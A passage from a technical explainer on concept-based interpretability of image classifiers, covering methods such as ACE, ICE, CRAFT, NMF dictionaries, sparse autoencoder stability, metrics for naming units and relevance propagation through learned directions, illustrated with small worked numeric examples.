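Both kinds of CAV also require someone to name the concept and collect examples. Doumanoglou and colleagues learn many pairs of w and p at once from unlabelled images. They treat the activation vector at each image position as a sum of producing directions, distractors and a constant. Their algorithm extends the rotation search described earlier but does not require the directions to be at right angles to each other.

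Each detecting direction has a threshold that turns its reading into a yes-or-no output. As in that earlier search, only a few detectors should respond at any one position. Training also penalises detectors that respond almost everywhere or almost nowhere.

The covariance formula then gives the producing directions, with a change to handle correlated concepts. A position that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so applying the formula to all positions would mix a negative amount of "tree" into the direction for "car". Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore apply it only to positions where the car detector detects a car. They assume that the strength of "car" at those positions varies independently of the other concepts. This could also help with concepts that tend to occur together, like red and triangles, but not if their strengths are correlated when both are present.

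One version of the algorithm also pushes each detecting direction w towards a right angle with the producing directions of all other concepts, so that a tree, for example, doesn't change the reading for cars.

Nothing so far ensures that the network uses these concepts. The algorithm therefore shifts an image's activations to a point where every detector's output is ambiguous, and favours directions for which the network's class prediction also becomes as uncertain as possible. This assumes that ambiguous concepts lead to uncertain predictions, which is plausible but may not hold for every network.

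The researchers first tested the method on synthetic activations with eight dimensions, three concepts and two distractors. Each detector matched one concept perfectly, and the producing directions matched the true ones. Without the right-angle rule, the typical error in the measured concept strengths rose from 0.06 to 0.31. If the formula had used all positions instead of only those with the concept, then with the numbers they chose, the result for each concept would have been its true direction minus about 0.4 times each of the other two directions. The data followed the method's assumptions exactly, so the test shows only that the algorithm works when those assumptions hold.

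The true directions are unknown in real networks, so they devised another check. They started from a picture that contains the concept, repeatedly changed the pixels to increase w · a, and recorded how the activations moved. If changing the pixels could move the activations in any direction, the path would follow w. Instead, in ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the producing directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the path. That allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, but random directions in layers with hundreds of neurons would be nearly at right angles. This is good evidence that p describes how the network's activations can change, at least for these artificial pictures.

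### Better detectors, but not more influential

Doumanoglou and colleagues compared their directions with neurons and other unsupervised methods on five networks, using the Broden labels only for scoring. In ResNet18, they learned 512 directions, as many as the layer has neurons. These detected 264 or 269 different concepts, depending on the version of the algorithm, compared with 204 for neurons and 63 for principal component analysis. The better version had an average precision score of 0.51, compared with 0.43 for neurons. In VGG16, the scores were much closer, at 0.31 for the learned directions and 0.29 for neurons. This measure is fairer than most of the others they report because it doesn't depend on each detector's threshold, which for neurons was the strict one from Network Dissection. The learned directions still had the advantage of being fitted to images from Broden.

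The learned directions were usually no more influential than the alternatives. Doumanoglou and colleagues moved the activations along each direction and measured how consistently the probability of each class rose or fell, on a scale from 0 to 1. In ResNet18, the average was 0.61 for the learned directions, 0.69 for neurons and 0.74 for principal components. In VGG16, however, the learned directions averaged 0.91 and neurons 0.87. The researchers suggest that directions that are harder to interpret mix several concepts and so affect more classes. If so, a low average isn't necessarily a fault, since a direction that affects only the zebra class would also have one.

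In a small experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise pictures of bishops, knights and rooks, with the word "rook" added as a watermark to half of the rook pictures. The network's accuracy was 93% on clean test pictures but 34% when all of them had the watermark, because it classified every piece as a rook. When set to find six directions, the algorithm found one that detects the watermark, without using labels. The corresponding direction that produces the watermark had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with a pattern-based CAV made from labelled pictures.

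They then used w to decide where the watermark was present and subtracted a multiple of p from the activations there. Accuracy on watermarked pictures rose to 65%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by one percentage point. Subtracting along w instead gave no improvement. The worked example suggests why. Subtracting s times w from (s, s + t) leaves (0, s + t), so the detector's output is zero but neuron 2 still contains the stripe signal. Subtracting s times p leaves (0, t), which contains only the brightness.

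## Concept dictionaries found without labels: CRAFT

A TCAV user who collects pictures of balls and hoops won't discover that a network recognises basketball pictures by the players' jerseys. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced ACE, in which an algorithm groups pieces of images and people then interpret the groups. ACE ranked jerseys as the most important concept for basketball in the classifier Inception-V3, ahead of the ball. The researchers inspected 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48.

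### Clustering pieces of images

ACE takes 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments at three scales, so that textures, object parts and whole objects can all become concepts. It resizes each segment to the network's input size, fills the area around it with grey, and records the activations in a late layer. K-means then groups the segments into 25 clusters by their distance in activation space.

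ACE then cleans up the clusters. It keeps the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre and drops clusters that are very small or come from only a few images, such as a cluster of many pieces of the same lawn. Each remaining cluster provides the examples for a CAV, and the TCAV score measures that cluster's importance.

To test whether the clusters were coherent, the researchers asked 30 people to find the odd one out in sets of six images. Participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts labelled by hand. ACE's high score partly reflects its clean-up step, which selects for coherence by removing everything far from a cluster's centre. When participants described a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

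The concepts also seem to affect the network's predictions. Ghorbani and colleagues placed examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes tested, Inception-V3 classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. For example, zebra skin was enough for the network to predict "zebra" without the animal's shape.

ACE sometimes finds what looks like the same concept several times. For one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network treats them differently or the clustering had split one concept into three.

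### From clusters to sums

Representing a segment's activation vector only by its cluster loses whatever distinguishes the segment from the cluster's centre, and can't capture that the segment shows both a wheel and a window. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) replaced clusters with weighted sums in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. Their method, ICE, approximates the activation vector at every position of a late layer as a weighted sum of a few shared directions. Running the rest of the network on these approximations shows how often the lost information changes the prediction.

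They compared three ways of finding the directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) preserved the predictions best, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) came close, and k-means did worst. They then tested interpretability with 157 people. Each person saw an image with one region highlighted and had to match the region to one of five concepts, each illustrated by example images. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

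| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74% | 66% | 38% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 63% | 45% | 40% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81% | 79% | 57% |

NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three settings, but significantly better than k-means only for Inception-V3. So the main reason to prefer NMF to clustering is that it preserves more of the network's behaviour. On ImageNet, people were about as confident with PCA as with NMF, so their confidence was not a reliable sign that they had understood a concept.

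Zhang and colleagues suggest that PCA does badly because its directions can have negative values. After a ReLU, activations are never negative, so the negative side of a component may not correspond to anything the network represents.

### Building a dictionary from crops

In *CRAFT* (2022, presented at a conference in 2023), Fel, Picard and colleagues keep NMF but apply it to crops of images. They object that ACE lets each segment belong to only one cluster, that its clean-up may discard useful information, and that its grey filling may itself influence the activations.

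The CRAFT paper also criticises ICE for finding localised concepts, treating grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This is hard to reconcile with how ICE works. ICE uses the same directions at every position, and a convolutional layer applies the same detectors everywhere, so both patches of grass should get similar codes. A clearer difference is that ICE describes single positions, while CRAFT describes whole crops.

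CRAFT starts with images that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, so it can help explain mistakes. When a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, Fel and colleagues used CRAFT to trace the error to two concepts. They interpret these as dirt and ski pants, both common in pictures of people shovelling.

The method crops the images, resizes the crops and runs them through the network. Many classifiers see crops during training, so these inputs are less unusual than segments on a grey background. In a convolutional network, CRAFT averages each channel over all positions. The result is a matrix A with one row per crop and one column per neuron. NMF then looks for matrices U and W that minimise

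½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖², with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

The columns of W are the dictionary elements, and each row of U is the code for one crop. CRAFT uses 25 elements in all its experiments.

Two of the concepts CRAFT found for the class "chain saw" look like the saw's engine and vegetation. Suppose a layer has three neurons, the engine element is (1, 0, 1) and the vegetation element is (0, 1, 1). (I.e. they keep whole numbers here instead of having length 1.) A crop with the code (2, 1) then has the activations

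2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 3)

Neuron 3 responds to both concepts, and 2 of its 3 units of activation come from the engine. We can't tell this from the activation alone, because three units of vegetation would produce the same value.

The elements are producing directions, because the activations are a sum of them weighted by the code, but they may not be good detecting directions. For example, the dot product of the engine element (1, 0, 1) with the activations (2, 1, 3) is 5, although the code for the engine is 2. CRAFT therefore finds the code for a new image by keeping W fixed and searching for the non-negative code that best reproduces the activations.

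The code usually reproduces the activations only approximately, and the explanation leaves out the difference. For the activations (2, 1, 2), the best code is about (1.67, 0.67), which gives (1.67, 0.67, 2.33).

Because U and W must be non-negative, elements can only add to each other. PCA can cancel the unwanted part of one element with another, but NMF can't, so NMF's elements tend to look more like parts of the activations. The constraint also encourages zeros in both matrices, which makes it easier to see which neurons belong to an element and which elements are present in a crop.

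### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

Some dictionary elements still combine things that people would separate. Fel and colleagues think this happens because a classifier has to bring all images of a class close together by its last layer, so distinctions that earlier layers made can disappear.

When an element is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the largest weights for it and factorises their activations from an earlier layer into a new dictionary. The new elements are sub-concepts of the original element, and the procedure can continue at still earlier layers.

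Fel and colleagues tested this on 36 people who worked in machine learning and 37 who didn't. In one task, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. Experts got 70% right for the original concepts and 75% for sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Non-experts got 61% and 67%, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

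In another task, participants saw a crop and decided whether it fitted better with its sub-concept or with the broader concept. Both groups chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. But a crop may fit better with a narrower set of similar images however that set was found. A comparison with sub-concepts from the original layer would have shown whether going to an earlier layer helped.

### Measuring importance with Sobol indices

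CRAFT measures each element's influence by weakening elements at random and recording how much the output changes. It draws a number Mᵢ between 0 and 1 for each element, multiplies the element's weight in the code by it, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. If Y is the resulting class logit, the total Sobol index of element i is

Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all M except Mᵢ) ] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance of Y as Mᵢ changes with all the other masks fixed, averaged over many settings of those masks. The denominator is the variance of Y when all the masks change.

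In the chain-saw example, suppose the logit is half of neuron 1's activation plus neuron 3's. The masked activations are (2M₁, M₂, 2M₁ + M₂), so

Y = M₁ + 2M₁ + M₂ = 3M₁ + M₂

The masks are independent and uniform, each with variance 1/12. The engine contributes 9/12 to the variance of the logit and vegetation contributes 1/12, so their indices are 0.9 and 0.1. Removing the engine completely would lower the logit only three times as much as removing vegetation, but the engine's index is nine times as large because variance scales with the square of the effect.

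TCAV would give both elements a score of 1, because a small step along either one always raises the logit and TCAV ignores the size of the increase. The Sobol index measures the size of an effect but ignores its sign. If the logit were 3M₁ − M₂, vegetation would lower the "chain saw" logit and still get an index of 0.1.

A total Sobol index also includes interactions. If the logit were M₁M₂, each element would matter only when the other was present, and each would have an index of 4/7. The indices can therefore add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of the output. Independent masks can also create combinations that rarely occur in real images, as can setting a neuron to zero.

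To compare Sobol indices with TCAV scores as measures of importance, Fel and colleagues removed concepts from the code in order of importance and tracked the logit, then added them back. Over 100,000 ImageNet images, the logit fell faster during removal and rose faster during addition when they ranked concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score. The same was true for dictionaries from PCA and independent component analysis.

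This test favours Sobol indices, because removing a concept is an extreme case of masking it, while TCAV predicts the effect of increasing it slightly. The test is still useful for anyone who wants to know what would happen without a concept. Both rankings used the same elements, so the result doesn't show whether those elements are better units than neurons.

### Can people predict the classifier?

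Fel and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT helps people predict what a classifier will do. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and an explanation. They then predicted its output for seven new images without explanations. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

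The three tasks used a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, a classifier of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and a classifier that confuses red foxes and kit foxes. The table compares CRAFT with ACE and two kinds of heatmap, Grad-CAM and saliency. CRAFT can also produce a heatmap for each concept, and one group saw CRAFT's explanations without these heatmaps.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red or kit fox |
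|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

CRAFT was most useful for huskies and wolves, where people predicted the classifier's output correctly 94% of the time, compared with 62% without explanations. Using concepts doesn't guarantee such a gain, since ACE also uses them and did worse than Grad-CAM. On leaves, CRAFT beat saliency by only about one percentage point, which means little with about 30 people in the CRAFT group.

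No method clearly helped people with the fox task, and those who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than those who saw none. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), presents CRAFT as a response to the finding that heatmaps can reveal simple biases but are ineffective in complex cases. The fox result suggests that showing people concepts doesn't always solve this problem.

These experiments compare CRAFT with heatmaps and ACE, but not with the neurons that most influenced the classifier. The benefit could therefore come from showing participants example images of what the network responds to, whether the unit is a neuron or a direction. Later human studies compare neurons and dictionary elements directly.

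### What the analyst still decides

CRAFT doesn't need concept labels, but the analyst still chooses the class, and each class gets its own dictionary. Vegetation may therefore have one direction in the chain saw dictionary and another in the golf ball dictionary. Someone who wants to know how a layer represents vegetation in general has to reconcile them.

The analyst also chooses the first layer, which elements to split, and the earlier layer used to split them. Fel and colleagues argue that recursion removes the need to choose a single layer in advance. In practice, it replaces that choice with several smaller ones, though the analyst can now look at the results before making them.

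The number of elements may be the hardest choice to justify. PCA keeps its earlier components when it adds another, but Zhang and colleagues point out that NMF finds a new set of directions each time the number changes. Moving from 25 elements to 26 can therefore change the first 25, even though the network is the same.

Even with all these choices fixed, the factorisation may not be unique. Suppose three crops have the activations (2, 1, 3), (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 3). The engine and vegetation elements reproduce them exactly, with the codes (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2). The elements (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3) also do so, with the codes (1, 0), (⅓, ⅓) and (0, 1), but each of these elements mixes engine and vegetation. Both solutions are non-negative and have zero reconstruction error, so neither criterion can be used to choose between them.

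Crops that show only one concept can rule out the mixed elements. If one crop contains only the engine, with activations (1, 0, 1), the mixed elements can't reproduce it, because both would add something to neuron 2. If another crop contains only vegetation, the original two elements are the only exact solution, apart from their order and scale. This is a good reason to use crops, since whole images are less likely to show a concept alone. It also suggests that concepts that always occur together will be hard to separate, as they were for CAVs.

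Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions may not be unique, but they are somewhat reassured by the low variation between runs in the experiments that removed and added concepts. This is weak evidence that the concepts are stable, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations equally well.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) measures the stability of NMF more directly, by fitting it five times to each of many vision models and comparing the resulting dimensions. It reports a median stability of 0.84, where 1 means perfect agreement, but individual dimensions ranged from 0.23 to 0.995. Most concepts found by NMF therefore seem fairly reproducible, but an analyst who runs it only once can't tell which ones are not.

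Standard NMF also requires non-negative activations. A layer that ends in a ReLU always meets this condition, but a transformer's residual stream generally doesn't. When activations can be negative, researchers can use semi-NMF, which allows negative numbers in the dictionary but not in the code. However, dictionary elements can then cancel each other in individual neurons.

### One problem with different constraints

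ACE, ICE and CRAFT all find concepts and then measure their importance. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) describe the first step as dictionary learning and the second as a form of attribution. The two steps are separate, so one could rank ACE's clusters by Sobol index or CRAFT's elements by TCAV score.

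Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, extend this account to sparse autoencoders. All the methods look for a code Z and a dictionary D that minimise

‖A − ZDᵀ‖²

and differ in what they allow Z and D to be.

| Method | Constraint |
|---|---|
| k-means | each code selects exactly one element |
| PCA | the elements are at right angles and have length 1 |
| NMF | the code and the dictionary contain no negative numbers |
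| Sparse autoencoder | a small network computes the code, and few entries are non-zero |

(They list ICE under PCA, although Zhang and colleagues recommended NMF.)

Neurons can also be written as a dictionary. If D contains the neuron axes, then Z equals A and the reconstruction error is zero. When activations are non-negative, this solution satisfies the constraints of both PCA and NMF. Low reconstruction error is therefore never a reason to prefer a learned dictionary to neurons. Preferring one requires another reason, such as that it describes each input with fewer elements or that its elements are easier to understand.

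Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are attractive for large models because they can be trained on small batches of activations. Fel and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from DINOv2, a vision transformer, using more than 250 million activation vectors per pass through the data. The SAEs reconstructed the activations better than variants of NMF did at the same sparsity, but retraining the same SAE gave a substantially different dictionary.

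### Do the same elements come back?

*Archetypal SAE* measures this instability by pairing each element from one run with an element from another so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. That average is the stability score. For example, if one run finds (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another finds (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the best pairing has similarities of 1 and 0.6, so the score is 0.8.

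The table shows the paper's results for DINOv2 with dictionaries of 2,000 elements. Convex NMF builds its elements from averages of the data, and RA-SAE is the method the paper introduces.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

Fel and colleagues, as a first approximation, take a score of about 0.5 to mean that half the concepts remain and unrelated ones replace the other half. The average alone can't establish this, because it would also be 0.5 if every element turned by 60 degrees. Either way, an analyst who named the elements from one run couldn't rely on finding them in the next.

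Stability is an advantage of neurons. They are part of the network, so repeating the analysis always gives the same neurons and a stability score of 1. But stability alone doesn't make a unit useful. Convex NMF is the most stable method in the table, but it is the worst at reconstructing the activations.

Fel and colleagues designed RA-SAE to combine the strengths of both approaches. They first use k-means to summarise the activations as 32,000 centres. Each dictionary element must then be a weighted average of these centres, plus a small correction. This constraint is meant to keep the SAE from learning directions that have little to do with real activations. For example, if the only centres were (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2), an element could be (1, 1, 2), halfway between them. It couldn't be (1, −1, 0) without a large correction, because no weighted average of the centres has a negative entry.

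The constraint seems to improve more than stability. Fel and colleagues compared dictionary elements with a network's final-layer weights for each class, which are directions the network certainly uses. With the largest dictionaries for a ResNet50, the average similarity between each class's weights and the closest element was 0.62 for RA-SAE and 0.31 for a TopK SAE. In DINOv2, RA-SAE elements detected individual objects in synthetic four-object collages with about 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for the TopK SAE.

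The claim about stability is more doubtful. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that the runs compared for archetypal SAEs start from the same k-means centres and therefore from identical dictionaries. This may be the only reason their final dictionaries agree. A fair test would let each run calculate its own centres, or give the ordinary SAEs a shared starting point too. The criticism doesn't directly affect the results on class weights and collages, which don't depend on comparing runs.

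Ordinary SAEs may also be more stable in some settings than in others. *FaCT* (2025), a method that traces classifications back to concepts, compares SAEs that allow 8, 16 or 32 active elements and reports stability scores of 0.76 and 0.70 for two layers of the classifier DenseNet-121. The network, data and layers all differ from those in the DINOv2 experiment, so it isn't clear which accounts for the higher scores.

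An explanation depends on the codes as well as the dictionary, so a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that codes often vary between runs even when the dictionaries are relatively stable. It calls an SAE identifiable only if independent training runs with unlimited data would produce approximately the same dictionary and the same codes, ignoring the order and sign of the elements.

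One possible cause is the encoder, the part of an SAE that computes the code. It is usually a single linear step followed by a simple nonlinear function, which is fast but may not find the best code for every input. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) instead searches for a sparse code for each input, and reports more consistent dictionaries and codes in vision and language models. CRAFT also searches for the best code for each image, but it requires the code to be non-negative rather than explicitly limiting the number of active elements.

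## Adapting explanation methods from neurons to directions

Showing, naming, locating and measuring a unit all require a number for each input. For a neuron, that number is its activation. For a dictionary element, it could be either the reading along the element or the element's weight in the code. These two values can differ.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and a dictionary has the elements d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). An input with two units of d₁ and one of d₂ has the activations

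a = 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8)

Its reading along d₁ is 2.6, but its code for d₁ is 2, because the other 0.6 comes from d₂. The earlier activations (3, 4) consist of d₂ alone, yet their reading along d₁ is 3. Ranking these inputs by their readings would put the wrong one first. This can't happen in an orthogonal basis, where the reading and the code are always equal.

### Showing a direction

Fel and colleagues illustrate a CRAFT element by showing the crops with the largest codes for it. This is equivalent to showing the images that most activate a neuron, but sign and scale need more care.

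After a ReLU, a neuron's activation is never negative, so the images at the bottom of the ranking are those that don't activate it. A reading along a direction can be negative, and the images with the most negative readings may have something in common too. In principal component analysis the sign of each component is arbitrary, so a researcher has to look at both ends of the ranking. NMF avoids this problem because its codes can't be negative.

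The scale of a code is also arbitrary. Doubling a dictionary element and halving its codes leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so a threshold like "code above 1" means different things for different elements. Thresholds based on a share of inputs, such as the top 10%, don't depend on scale, but they can fail for rarely active elements. If an element has a non-zero code for only 0.1% of inputs, nearly all of its "top 10%" are zeros.

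Synthetic images also need a different objective, because increasing the dot product alone could favor activations that are poorly aligned with the direction. For d₂, the vector (10, 0) has a dot product of 6 and activates only neuron 1, while (3, 4) points exactly along d₂ but has a dot product of only 5. Fel and colleagues therefore use an objective from earlier work that multiplies the dot product by the cosine similarity. This gives 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 for the first vector and 5 × 1 = 5 for the second.

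### Testing a name

Any method that scores how well a description fits a neuron can do the same for a direction, since it needs only the unit's value on each input and a label for whether that input fits the description. The score may not be meaningful, however. Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 metrics with two simple tests. In one, they started with a good description of a unit and randomly removed half of its positive labels, which made the description too narrow. In the other, they added random positive labels until there were twice as many, which made it too broad. A reliable metric should give a lower score in both cases. The units they tested included neurons and linear probes, which are directions fitted to labelled examples.

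Only five metrics clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. The most common human evaluation, which measures the share of a unit's top inputs that fit the name, never gave a lower score for labels that were too broad. Accuracy fell for only 24% of units when labels were missing.

Most of the failures occur because units are often active on very few inputs. Suppose a name fits every input that activates a unit, but also fits an equal number of inputs that don't. The table shows the resulting scores for a common unit and a rare one. AUC is the chance that a random active input fits the name better than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half.

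| Metric | Unit active on 20% of inputs | Unit active on 0.1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.9995 |
| Correlation | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The name is equally bad in both columns, but accuracy and AUC are nearly perfect for the rare unit. Sparse autoencoders are designed to produce elements that are rarely active. When neurons and directions are compared, accuracy could therefore make the names of these elements look better than the names of neurons, even if both were equally wrong.

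The choice of test inputs can cause the same problem. Some studies of language models take half of their sample from a unit's strongest activations and half at random. Correlation passes both tests with uniform sampling but fails with this mix. For the rare unit in the table, 25 random inputs have only about a 2.5% chance of including one that wrongly fits the name, so the test would rarely detect that the name is too broad.

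Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on units with known functions, such as the output neurons for each class. They measured how well each metric ranked correct names above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Correlation scored highest, averaging 0.88, compared with 0.81 for F1 and IoU and 0.67 for the share of top inputs that fit. They suspect that F1 and IoU do worse because both metrics reduce each activation to on or off, and no single threshold suits every unit.

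Correlation seems especially suitable for directions because it needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the scale of the readings. Unlike cosine similarity, it also stays the same when a constant is added to every reading, as happens when a researcher stops subtracting the layer's average activations. If a unit's readings for four inputs are (1, 0, 0, 0) and only the first input fits the name, both metrics equal 1. Adding 1 to every reading lowers the cosine similarity to 0.76 but leaves the correlation at 1.

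### Locating a direction

In a convolutional layer, a researcher can calculate the reading along a direction separately at each position, which gives a heatmap like that of a single channel. To find which pixels matter, the researcher can also use ordinary backpropagation to calculate how the reading changes with each pixel. This works because the reading w · a is a fixed weighted sum of the activations. It also works for a sparse autoencoder's code, because the encoder is a small network with an explicit formula.

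CRAFT's codes are harder to trace back to pixels. CRAFT averages each channel over all positions, so the code doesn't show where in the image a concept is, and there is no formula for the code to differentiate. With the dictionary W fixed, CRAFT instead searches for the code u that minimises

½‖a − Wu‖², with u ≥ 0

This is called non-negative least squares. Doumanoglou and colleagues consider it a disadvantage of NMF that every new input requires solving such a problem instead of calculating a dot product.

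One could try to replace the search with a pseudo-inverse, a matrix that directly gives the best code when negative numbers are allowed. For the dictionary with d₁ and d₂, it gives

u₁ = a₁ − 0.75a₂

u₂ = 1.25a₂

For the activations (2.6, 0.8), the pseudo-inverse correctly gives the code (2, 1). But for (0.3, 0.8), it gives (−0.3, 1), which has a negative amount of d₁. The best non-negative code is (0, 0.82). The derivatives are also wrong, because the pseudo-inverse makes u₂ depend only on neuron 2. When d₁ is absent, u₂ equals 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂, which depends on both neurons. NMF encourages zeros in the code, so inputs with absent elements, for which the pseudo-inverse fails, are normal.

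### Differentiating without a formula

Fel and colleagues solve this by differentiating the conditions that the best code must satisfy. These are known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

Wᵀ(Wu − a) = ū

u ≥ 0, ū ≥ 0, and uᵢūᵢ = 0 for every element i

Here ūᵢ is the rate at which the objective would increase if uᵢ increased. If element i is present, this rate must be zero, because otherwise a slightly larger or smaller uᵢ would give a better code. If the element is absent, the rate can't be negative, because otherwise adding some of it would lower the objective. For the activations (0.3, 0.8), ū is about (0.19, 0), so adding d₁ would make the reconstruction worse.

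The equations among these conditions can be written together as F(u, ū, a) = 0. If the activations change slightly, u and ū must also change so that F stays at zero. The implicit function theorem turns this requirement into a formula for the derivatives:

∂(u, ū)/∂a = −(∂F/∂(u, ū))⁻¹ ∂F/∂a

The formula depends only on the solution, so we don't need to backpropagate through every step of the search. When d₁ and d₂ are both present, the derivatives of u₁ are (1, −0.75). Raising neuron 2's activation lowers u₁ because u₂ rises, and d₂ then accounts for more of neuron 1's activation. When d₁ is absent, the derivatives of u₁ are zero and those of u₂ are (0.6, 0.8). A dictionary element therefore has no single detecting direction, because its read-out depends on which other elements are present.

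The usual NMF software returns u but not ū, so Fel and colleagues wrote their own solver. Calculating the inverse matrix would take a lot of computation, so they solve the corresponding system of equations iteratively instead. Backpropagation then continues as usual from the activations to the pixels and gives a heatmap for each element, which they call a concept attribution map. Methods that don't use gradients can also make these maps, by hiding parts of the image and recomputing the code each time.

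This approach has limits. The derivative doesn't exist at the point where an element switches on, just as ReLU has no derivative at zero. Because an absent element's derivatives are zero, a gradient-based map can't show which pixels kept it out of the code. More importantly, the maps show which pixels affect the code but not whether the code affects the predicted class.

### Following the class score through a direction

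Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can connect pixels, neurons and the class score in a single calculation by distributing the class score backwards through the network. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron's sum, and that neuron has received a relevance of 8, the inputs get 6 and 2. In its basic form, LRP preserves the total relevance from layer to layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the class score.

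*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses this to make a heatmap for each channel. The method passes relevance back through the chosen channel and sets it to zero for the others in that layer. This affects only the backward calculation, so the network's prediction is unchanged. For a picture of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mostly highlights the head. The separate maps show a channel for red spots, one for black eyes and two for dots, and the dots on the bird's torso are the most relevant feature.

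For each channel, they also show the example images in which its relevance is highest, because the images that activate it most aren't necessarily those where it matters most for the prediction. The same channel can then have different examples for different classes.

Achtibat and colleagues assume for simplicity that each channel encodes one concept. To use the method for directions, one first needs something to filter, because a direction that combines many neurons has no channel of its own. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, therefore insert a "virtual layer", which changes the basis and immediately changes it back:

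a → h = Uᵀa → Uh = UUᵀa = a

The columns of U are directions at right angles to each other, so the network's output stays the same, as it did when Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's axes. But h now contains one number for each direction, and relevance can be filtered there as if the directions were neurons. The relevance of direction k is

Rₖ = (uₖ · a)(uₖ · c)

where uₖ is column k of U, and cⱼ is neuron j's relevance divided by its activation. With the simpler attribution method used earlier, c is just the gradient. For the activations (3, 4), the gradient (2, −1) and the rotated basis from the first section, the formula gives the same contributions as before, 2 and 0. Chormai and colleagues prove that any orthogonal U preserves the total of the neurons' contributions.

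Most of their explanations use groups of directions, called subspaces, instead of single directions. They divided the 512 dimensions of one layer in the image classifier VGG16 into four subspaces for each class. For "basketball", the four subspaces seemed to represent the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

The researchers chose the subspaces for their relevance to the class, whereas principal component analysis looks for directions in which the activations are large or vary a lot, even if the later layers ignore them. To test a single direction, they removed patches of the image in order of the relevance that passed through it and measured how quickly the class score fell, with lower values meaning a faster fall. In one version of VGG16, the most relevant direction scored 5.36, compared with 7.67 for the most relevant neuron and 9.28 for a random direction. The learned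 direction also did better than the neuron in the other five settings. The comparison favours learned directions, because the search could have returned a neuron axis if that had been most relevant. However, the researchers tested the learned directions on new images, so overfitting doesn't explain the difference.

### Relevance with overlapping directions

The virtual layer needs a change if the directions aren't at right angles. With d₁ and d₂ as the columns of U, UUᵀ would turn (2.6, 0.8) into (3.92, 1.76), and the next layer would receive the wrong activations. Chormai and colleagues adapted their layer for one set of concept vectors with this problem. A general solution is to use different vectors to read the concepts and to write them back. If wₖ is the detecting direction for element k, its relevance is

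Rₖ = (wₖ · a)(dₖ · c)

For a = (2.6, 0.8) and c = (2, −1), the relevance of d₁ is 2 × 2 = 4 and that of d₂ is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. They sum to 4.4, the same total as for the neurons. Using d₁ and d₂ for reading as well as writing would give a total of 6.08, because the overlap between them would count twice.

This also means that the relevance of d₁ depends on the rest of the dictionary. If the other element were (0, 1) instead of d₂, d₁ would have a code of 2.6 and a relevance of 5.2, even though the network, the input and d₁ itself would be the same. So we can't say how much a direction contributes without specifying the other directions.

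### Removing one element without damaging another

Ablating a neuron usually means setting its activation to zero. There are two natural ways to ablate a dictionary element, and they give different results unless the elements are at right angles.

The first is to project the element out, which removes everything the activations have along its direction:

a − (d₁ · a)d₁ = (2.6, 0.8) − 2.6(1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

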